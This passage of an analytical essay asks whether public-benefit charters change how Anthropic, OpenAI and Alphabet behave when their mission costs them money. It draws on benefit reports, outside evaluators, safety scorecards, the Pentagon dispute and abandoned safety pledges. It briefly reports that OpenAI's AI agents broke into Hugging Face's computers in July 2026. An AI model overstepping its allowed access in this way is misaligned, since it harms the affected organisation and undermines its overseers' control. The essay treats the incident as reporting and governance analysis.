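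| Result | Medical research that finishes sooner | Estimable |
| Result | Which countries and income groups use the model | Measurable |
| Result | Whether the gains and risks fall fairly | Disputed |
| Result | Whether the release helps humanity in the long term | Disputed |

Two of the three measurable entries would appear in any company's accounts. The last row, the purpose in Anthropic's charter, is probably the hardest to measure.

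Disputed entries can also decide the result. Suppose the testing would halve the chance of a serious accident. People disagree about whether that chance is 1% or 0.1%, and about whether the accident would do $100 billion or $1 trillion of damage. The average damage that the testing would prevent is then:

| Chance without testing | If an accident costs $100 billion | If an accident costs $1 trillion |
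|---|---|---|
| 1% | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 0.1% | $50 million | $500 million |

Only one of these four figures is more than the $1.7 billion the delay would cost the company. The comparison is imperfect because the public would lose less than the company if customers could use a rival's model in the meantime, and more if patients were waiting for research that required this model.

Experience would not settle the disagreement quickly. Under both estimates, the chance of a year without an accident was at least 99% even if the company skipped the testing, so one safe year would not show which estimate was right.

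Some people would also reject the calculation altogether. Moore wanted his accounts to cover justice as well as welfare. Someone who says the company had no right to put them in danger will not be satisfied by a good average result.

### What the companies disclose

Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to provide a statement covering the directors' objectives, the standards they chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The law does not require an outside standard or an audit, so a company can choose goals it expects to meet and then report that it has met them.

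Some other states require benefit corporations to publish their reports, but *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, found that fewer than one company in ten had complied. These were mostly small companies in the first years of a new law, so the figure may be a poor guide to how a company as closely watched as Anthropic would behave. Even basic data on benefit corporations has been hard to assemble, according to NYU Law (2026), although a newer database has helped.

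A narrow promise is much easier to check than a broad one. Kickstarter, which helps artists and inventors raise money from the public, became a public benefit corporation in 2015. Its charter commits it to giving 5% of its after-tax profit to arts education and groups that fight inequality. Anyone with access to its accounts could check that it made the payment, but the accounts wouldn't show whether the money reduced inequality.

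Anthropic has promised to publish a benefit report every year. Its president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that the report contains "concrete proof of our progress". The report's web page, *Public Benefit Report*, lists five broad goals worded as outcomes, such as "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". This is more ambitious than listing the company's activities.

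The evidence in the foreword is more modest. The World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak and can now write its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. That saves time, but the outcome people care about is fewer deaths. In Burkina Faso, clinic data that Claude had organised showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The aid team is now working on the problem. The benefit will depend on whether more women get help, and the team will deserve much of the credit if they do.

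Anthropic also asks its users about their lives. In one study, nearly 81,000 of them described how they used AI and what they hoped and feared from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. This covers much more than an ordinary satisfaction survey. But the company invited people who already used Claude, so the study can't show how AI affects people who don't use Claude.

Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts but not their results. For example, the 5% of shares in the Public Benefit Fund shows how much Anthropic may give, but not what the gifts achieve. He also notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI only once and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow.

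Chakravorti and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including the case of a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm. He also wants a second prospectus, a "Public Risk Statement", which would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. These are useful questions that a company could answer. The register is less useful for measuring total harm because it misses unreported cases. Many of its cases also involve systems that Anthropic did not make.

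Some of Anthropic's most useful figures concern its own operations. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures don't measure public benefit, but a decline in oversight could warn outsiders of trouble before anyone was hurt.

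OpenAI's first statement may not be due until October 2027, two years after its restructuring, and only its shareholders have to receive it.

### Benefit produced and harm avoided

A company can point to a benefit it has produced, such as a faster Ebola report, but it can't claim to have avoided a harm without saying what would have happened otherwise. Safety work therefore looks worse in a benefit report than it should, because there is often nothing to show when it succeeds.

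Anthropic's figures on software flaws show how hard the estimate can be. The foreword says that security workers used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws before attackers could exploit them. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed on Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, and another 4,866 reported to the people who maintain the software.

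Most flaws never lead to an attack either. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, as Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). If that rate applied to the 33,000, fixing them all would stop attackers from using about 460. The true number could be higher if attackers prefer serious flaws, or lower if they would have used other flaws instead.

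A company can estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents if the harm happens often. It can compare fraud before and after adding the safeguard, as an insurer compares accident rates. It can't do that for a catastrophe that has never happened, so it has to measure something related, such as how often testers can get dangerous instructions from a model. If they succeeded in 40 of 1,000 attempts at first and in only 5 of 1,000 after three months of further work, that would be good evidence that the model had become safer. It would not show how many people would have tried to use the instructions, or how many would have succeeded.

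### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders can check some of this work if the companies let them in. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describe the terms:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with access much like an employee's; other evaluators get less | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope |
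| Who controls publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions; other evaluators have more limited rights | The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic intends its evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as its oversight of AI agents. This is a large improvement on a benefit report the company writes about itself. An evaluator who sees the test results can judge whether the researchers' case for three more months is strong. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR has also questioned the methods behind risk reports.

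Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings. If OpenAI asked for a delay and the evaluator agreed, a report criticising a release could appear after the model was on sale. Evaluators also depend on staff to talk to them, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers may have discouraged staff from doing so.

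Moore (2012) wrote in *Recognizing Public Value in K-12 Education* that a school governance system makes schools accountable only when the people in charge have information about performance and good or bad results have consequences. Evaluators supply the information, but someone else has to impose the consequences, such as a trustee who replaces a director or a regulator who issues a fine.

### Safety scorecards

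Scorecards let the public compare companies from the outside. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, published an expert panel's grades for companies. SaferAI, another nonprofit, published ratings of how well companies manage risk.

| | Future of Life Institute | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
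| xAI | D | 18% |

The two scorecards ranked the four companies in the same order, which is mildly reassuring, although both relied heavily on the same public documents. The two companies with a public mission came first, but four companies are far too few to show that a charter made the difference. The low marks are probably more informative, since even the best company fell far short of full marks.

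Scorecards mostly grade policies and disclosures, so a company can raise its score by publishing a better plan without following it. The scorecard's designers also choose how much each item counts. That is reasonable for a private group offering advice, but Moore had a public decision in mind.

Evaluators and scorecards also mostly measure danger. They could help directors decide whether a model needs more testing, but would be little help in deciding whether faster medical research is worth the remaining risk.

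### Whether boards can judge without a measure

Defenders of charters can reply that directors often judge things they haven't measured, as when they choose a chief executive, protect the company's reputation or fund research that may produce nothing for ten years. Moore and Khagram themselves note that businesses need more than financial figures to manage well. Directors who can judge a company's culture without a number can presumably also judge whether a model is safe enough to sell.

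This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a charter is meaningless without a measure. But most of these commercial judgements eventually show up in profits. When Novo Nordisk invested in GLP-1 drugs, nobody could measure the value of the research, but later sales showed that the investment was a good decision. If the drugs had failed, the losses would have made that clear, and the foundation could have replaced the managers.

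Directors will probably see no accident whether they require three months of testing before releasing a model or skip it. They therefore learn little about whether they were right, and a board could make the same mistake for years. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell an honest misjudgement from an excuse to release the model early.

Before each release, directors could write down what they expect to happen, including how much misuse, and what would make them withdraw the model. After 20 releases, they could compare their forecasts with what happened, which would make their judgement easier to check. This should work for common harms such as fraud.

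To guard against a possible catastrophe, a company could set a limit on something it can measure. For example, it could delay any model that gives testers dangerous instructions in more than 5 of 1,000 attempts. Somebody would still have to choose that limit, and the company could later raise it to 10. But if the company had published the limit, outsiders could see the change and ask for the reason.

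## What the companies did when the mission was costly

Outsiders may be unable to measure how much good a company does, but they can often see what it gave up. A company with a mission should behave differently from one that seeks only profit when public benefit and profit conflict. Most of the time, both would sell a useful product to willing customers, so their behaviour reveals little about a charter.

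### A test for costly decisions

A decision is good evidence that a public-benefit mission guided a company if it meets three conditions:

- The decision cost the company money.
- The people who made it expected that cost.
- Commercial motives do not explain it as well as the mission does.

Suppose Anthropic's directors approved the three months of testing after hearing that it would cost $1.7 billion. That decision would meet the first two conditions, but it would fail the third if Anthropic was short of computing power and could not have served many customers during those months anyway.

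A decision counts against a charter if the company knowingly sacrificed its mission and if money explains the choice better than the mission does. This is harder to show, because a developer can nearly always argue that staying ahead of less careful rivals is part of its mission.

The public record is also incomplete. It includes the sacrifices companies announce and the broken promises critics collect, but neither side can list the products a company quietly dropped or the warnings its managers ignored. One critics' list, *Artificial Guarantees* by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts the claim that Anthropic would not advance the state of the art with the company's boast that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "raises the industry bar for intelligence".

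### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic was willing to do military work, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court opinion for most of these dates:

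- **January 2026:** Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.
- **24 February:** Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept.
- **26 February:** Anthropic refused.
- **27 February:** President Trump announced that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk.
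- **6 March:** The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove those products within 180 days.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August a federal judge in California found that the response was unlawful retaliation, as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under another law. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

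The $200 million contract was a small loss, roughly five days' revenue at Anthropic's February sales rate of about $14 billion a year. The designation was a much bigger threat, because military contractors might stop using Claude too. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars of business (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Even $2 billion would be about 6% of the $33.2 billion it took in during the first nine months of 2026.

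The company gave that estimate while suing over the damage, so it had a reason to make the damage sound large. A few months earlier, when it had a reason to play the damage down, Amodei (2026) assured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them. Both statements could be true if the affected customers were few but large, or if others stayed away out of caution.

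Anthropic clearly knew the risk. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published with the refusal, lists the government's threats, including the supply chain label and the use of a law that might force the company to remove its safeguards.

The refusal also had commercial advantages. Within days Claude was the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States, and Anthropic's position probably appealed to researchers who might otherwise have worked for a competitor. Amodei argued that current AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and a company might refuse to sell an unreliable product simply to protect its reputation. But three competitors accepted similar terms, which suggests that refusing was not the obvious business decision.

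This refusal is the best example of a costly decision in Anthropic's record, but it is weaker evidence that the charter influenced the company. Amodei cited conscience, democratic values and the limits of the technology as reasons for the refusal, and did not mention the charter or the trust. Directors of an ordinary company could probably have defended the same decision under the business judgment rule.

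Anthropic tried to limit the damage. In March Amodei apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post and offered the military its models at nominal cost during the changeover. Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* mocked this as grovelling, although Anthropic kept both exceptions.

Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic knew it would lose that revenue, but some of those firms might have used Claude to build competing models, and the decision was popular in Washington. Amodei presented the decision as protecting America's lead in AI, a narrower aim than the charter's aim of benefiting humanity.

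### Models that Anthropic held back

Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it. The company's leaders later said they wanted to do more safety work and feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023.

This delay was longer than the three months in the running example, and Anthropic may have given up more by it than by any other decision. But nobody knew then how popular chatbots would be, including OpenAI, which described ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic could not have estimated the value of what it was giving up, so the decision only partly meets the second condition.

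In April 2026 the company held back another model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including large technology companies, so that they could fix their software first. It later began selling Fable, a version of its strongest model with more safeguards. Anyone can now buy Fable, while organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, the same model without some of those safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, November 2026).

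Anthropic surely lost some sales by restricting Mythos, and must have expected to. However, the model was expensive to run and the company was short of computing power. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also good advertising, and keeping it from the public makes it harder for rivals to copy. The restriction was probably a real sacrifice, but smaller than the lost sales suggest, since Anthropic could charge the selected organisations and sell to everyone else later.

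### The promise to stop training

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets rules for handling dangerous abilities in new models. In the original version, the company promised to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic published a third version without that promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors went ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and requires regular public reports on risk. *Time* reported that the company still intends to delay development if its leaders think both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

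By dropping the promise, Anthropic avoided a potentially enormous cost, and it knew what it was giving up. The third condition is the difficult one because Kaplan's reason fits the mission as well as the business. If four rivals would build the same dangerous model anyway, a pause by Anthropic might do little except put a less careful company in the lead.

But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was meant to bind the company when pausing became expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it before it had ever forced a pause. Rivals can use the same reasoning, and if every company waits for the others, none of them slows down. OpenAI had already reserved the right, in April 2025, to relax its own safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

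Anthropic therefore wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own, but will do the rest of what it calls "pacing the frontier" only if the industry does. He also thinks the company plays down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and notes its claim that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its research. Telling investors this suggests that Anthropic does not plan to slow down alone.

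However, an agreement to slow down may be illegal. In September 2026, Noovo Info's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI et Google sont accusées d'avoir conclu un accord illégal* (2026) carried an Associated Press report on a lawsuit accusing the four developers of agreeing to slow their work. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Even if the suit fails, it may make the companies more wary of such agreements.

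Anthropic has made its most expensive commitment depend on a condition it may need government help to meet. The companies could show they are serious by asking for specific rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have said about regulation and finds a variety of proposals without clear rules.

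### OpenAI's mission statement and safety teams

Until recently, OpenAI's tax filings described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, submitted late in 2025, describes the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) "benefits all of humanity", according to Bizz Buzz. Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at The Fletcher School of Tufts University, thinks the change signals that OpenAI puts profit above safety.

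The change in wording is poor evidence by itself, because OpenAI neither earned nor saved money by deleting a word. The new wording is also close to that of the 2018 OpenAI Charter, a policy document the company had quoted for years. OpenAI's agreement with California still requires safety decisions to follow the mission.

OpenAI's 2018 charter also contains a much more demanding promise, which Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026) calls the "assist clause". If a project that shares OpenAI's values and cares about safety comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. OpenAI has never done this. Since it decides for itself whether a rival is close enough and careful enough, it can put off helping indefinitely without openly breaking the promise.

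OpenAI's treatment of its safety staff is better evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a page by critics of the restructuring, lists four teams that the company closed in about two years:

- **Superalignment**, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people.
- **AGI Readiness**, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI.
- **Mission Alignment**, which promoted the mission inside the company.
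- **Preparedness**, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes.

OpenAI has said that when it closed some of these teams, it gave their work to others. But in July 2023 it had also pledged the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received that share and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

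OpenAI could use the computing power it withheld from safety research for its products, so it saved money to the detriment of its mission. Its managers must have known this when they refused the team's requests. They may have believed that better products would fund more safety work later, but the pledge was meant to protect the team from that argument. This is probably the clearest case described here of a company putting profit ahead of its mission.

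### Releases that OpenAI delayed

In February 2019, OpenAI also withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text, because people might use it for deception. It released the full version in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to sell, so the delay cost it little or no revenue.

The release of GPT-4 is a better test. OpenAI said it spent six months making the model safer before releasing it in March 2023, twice as long as the researchers in the running example want. The company had paying customers by then, but no close competitor.

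OpenAI moved faster with GPT-4o in 2024, when it faced more competition, than it had with GPT-4. The *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the model's safety tests into about a week to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its teams. GPT-4o may have needed less testing because it was not a great leap beyond GPT-4. Still, the shorter testing is what one would expect if OpenAI prioritized safety mainly when doing so did little harm to its business.

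In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download, the second time to run more safety tests. It released the model in August. The extra tests made sense because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. But OpenAI was giving the model away, so it again lost little revenue by waiting.

None of these delays shows that OpenAI would accept a loss of $1.7 billion to test a model it was ready to sell.

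### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed several other safety incidents and set up a process for reporting them. It also asked California's governor to strengthen the state's AI safety law with shutdown controls and independent audits.

These steps could cost OpenAI money, especially if the audits became compulsory. But a company that cared only about profit might also have taken all of them in the same situation. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, California was investigating it, and the attack was already public. *OpenAI Report Card* criticizes the company because its reforms are still voluntary and it disclosed the other incidents only after the scandal. Full disclosure before the press knew anything would have been better evidence that OpenAI was acting on its mission.

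In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to its board. The agreement with California required a second director from outside the company's board by late October, and Christiano filled that seat, so the appointment was not a voluntary sacrifice. But choosing him rather than someone less likely to object may reflect more concern for safety than the requirement called for.

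OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. This might count as evidence on the other side, but too little is known about what they shared to apply the test.

The company's leaders may also have private interests. *OpenAI Report Card* draws on documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit to put Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. A contract that favoured one of those companies would serve neither humanity nor OpenAI's shareholders. A decision against the mission can therefore serve a leader's private interests instead of shareholder value, though the stakes do not show that any contract was a bad one.

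### Alphabet, with no public benefit in its charter

If charters make a difference, Alphabet should be less willing than Anthropic or OpenAI to lose money for the public's benefit. The companies' responses to the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" can be compared unusually directly, because they faced it at about the same time. The accounts of how Alphabet and xAI responded come from *Corporate Power*, an anonymous summary, so they are less certain than the others.

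| Company | Public benefit in its charter | Response to the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Refused to drop its two exceptions |
| OpenAI | Yes | Accepted lawful use, and said the contract also protected limits on surveillance and weapons |
| Alphabet | No | Accepted lawful use on unclassified systems |
| xAI | Not since 2024 | Accepted unrestricted lawful use |

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. Altman soon admitted that it had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added clearer language on domestic surveillance. If those limits hold in practice, OpenAI may have obtained much of what Anthropic wanted without a break with the government. If they depend on what the government considers lawful, OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic refused. Both companies have a public benefit in their charters, but they responded differently, and OpenAI's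 position ended up closer to Alphabet's.

Alphabet had refused military work earlier. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company's AI helped the military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It then dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it was not sure the work would fit its new principles. It also lacked some of the required government approvals, so it might not have won.

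Google's promise lasted until February 2025, when it removed the ban on weapons from its principles. Briefly's *How AI Companies Got Caught Up in US Military Efforts* describes a general move towards military work between 2024 and early 2025, and attributes it to economic pressure, because defence offers large, long-term funding. OpenAI ended its own ban on military uses in 2024, and Anthropic began working with Palantir, a defence contractor. The companies with charters moved in the same direction as Alphabet, though Anthropic stopped sooner.

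Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, before ChatGPT appeared, but kept it from the public. After ChatGPT's success, Google executives told staff that a company of its size had more to lose from a chatbot's mistakes. That is a commercial reason for the same decision Anthropic made in 2022, so a company that holds back a product can easily look public-spirited when it is protecting its business.

Safety grades also do not divide the companies neatly by charter. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) again gave Anthropic the highest grade and ranked it first in five of six areas, but Google DeepMind, which has no public-benefit charter, was still in the top three with OpenAI. This suggests that a company can have good safety practices without such a charter.

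### The AI Now Institute's study

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), the fullest comparison of these companies, examines the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside what each company did. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, published it in November 2026. The companies' structures differ, so a difference in conduct might show that structure matters.

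Lévesque found that all three companies end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". They do so because AI is so expensive to build that they have to keep investors interested. *Coming Soon* (2026), Lévesque's announcement of the study, adds that stock market listings increase this pressure. But listings also give critics new ways to act. They can buy shares and campaign as shareholders, and they can use the additional information that securities law requires public companies to disclose.

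The general finding fits most of the record. OpenAI's broken pledge of computing power, Google's return to weapons work and Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause were all consistent with financial incentives. But "any tensions" is too strong, because Anthropic seems to have put its mission ahead of money, at least at first, when it refused the Pentagon's terms at some risk to its business.

The study also cannot isolate the effect of a charter, because it compares only three companies and they differ in their founders, age and sources of money as well as in structure. Alphabet can fund AI from advertising, for example, while Anthropic has had to raise money from outsiders. If Anthropic behaved somewhat better than Alphabet, the reason might be its founders rather than its charter. If it behaved no better, its greater need for capital might have cancelled out the benefit of its charter.

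A charter could also change how much a company concedes to its mission, even if commercial interests still prevail. For example, if researchers wanted three months of testing, directors might allow three weeks because of the charter when they would otherwise have allowed none. A study that records only whether commercial interests prevailed would count three weeks of testing and no testing as the same outcome.

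CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026) gives more weight to structure. It argues that a company's form shapes its ability to serve the public, and that combining profit incentives with nonprofit oversight makes the structure incoherent. This is compatible with Lévesque's result, since the forms tried so far may all be too weak even if a stronger one is possible.

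### Reputation, founders' beliefs and fear of regulation

Reputation is a plausible commercial reason for many of these decisions, particularly at Anthropic, which markets itself to large companies as trustworthy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company's warnings to investors cover the Pentagon dispute and Amodei's reputation as well as danger to humanity. A company that treats its chief executive's reputation as a business asset has a financial reason to let him keep a public promise.

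Reputation influences a company most when outsiders can see its decisions. Concern for reputation helps explain the refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the careful release of Mythos. It would give directors less reason to approve three months of testing if nobody outside the company knew the researchers had requested it.

The founders' beliefs are harder to separate from the charter. The people who founded Anthropic left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, then wrote the charter, created the trust and ran the company. They might well have refused the Pentagon's terms even if Anthropic had been an ordinary corporation. Their beliefs may have produced both the charter and the refusal, in which case the charter did not cause the refusal. The charter could still matter later if new leaders with weaker beliefs felt bound by it.

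Fear of regulation would explain OpenAI's conduct after July 2026 fairly well. It would also explain the plan described in Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Companies that expect strict laws have a reason to write milder rules first, although a good standards body could still make models safer.

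Anthropic knew that its refusal in February would provoke the most powerful customer and regulator in the country. A company afraid of the government would have given in, so fear cannot explain the refusal.

### How much a few cases can show

A simple calculation shows that these comparisons are only weak evidence about whether charters matter. Suppose a company with a charter has a 60% chance of refusing a demand like the Pentagon's if charters matter, and a 30% chance if they don't. Someone who is undecided starts out with a 50% chance that charters matter.

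| Evidence | Chance that charters matter |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Anthropic refuses | 67% |
| Anthropic refuses and OpenAI accepts | 53% |

OpenAI's acceptance offsets nearly all of the evidence from Anthropic's refusal, which would look persuasive alone. If there were 20 independent cases and 12 were refusals, the odds that charters matter would be about 47 to 1. The percentages behind these estimates are invented, and different ones would give different results, but two cases that point in opposite directions should not change a reasonable reader's view much.

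Decisions at one company are also not independent. The same few founders were behind Anthropic's delay of Claude in 2022, its refusal in February 2026 and its limits on Mythos, so these sacrifices are not three separate tests of its charter.

A case in which the charter conflicted with the founders' wishes would be more useful. If Anthropic's founders wanted to release a model and the directors chosen by the trust made them wait three months, at a known cost of $1.7 billion, the delay would be hard to attribute to the founders' beliefs or a wish for good publicity. No such dispute at Anthropic has become public. The closest case at OpenAI was the board's attempt to remove Altman in 2023, and he was back within five days.
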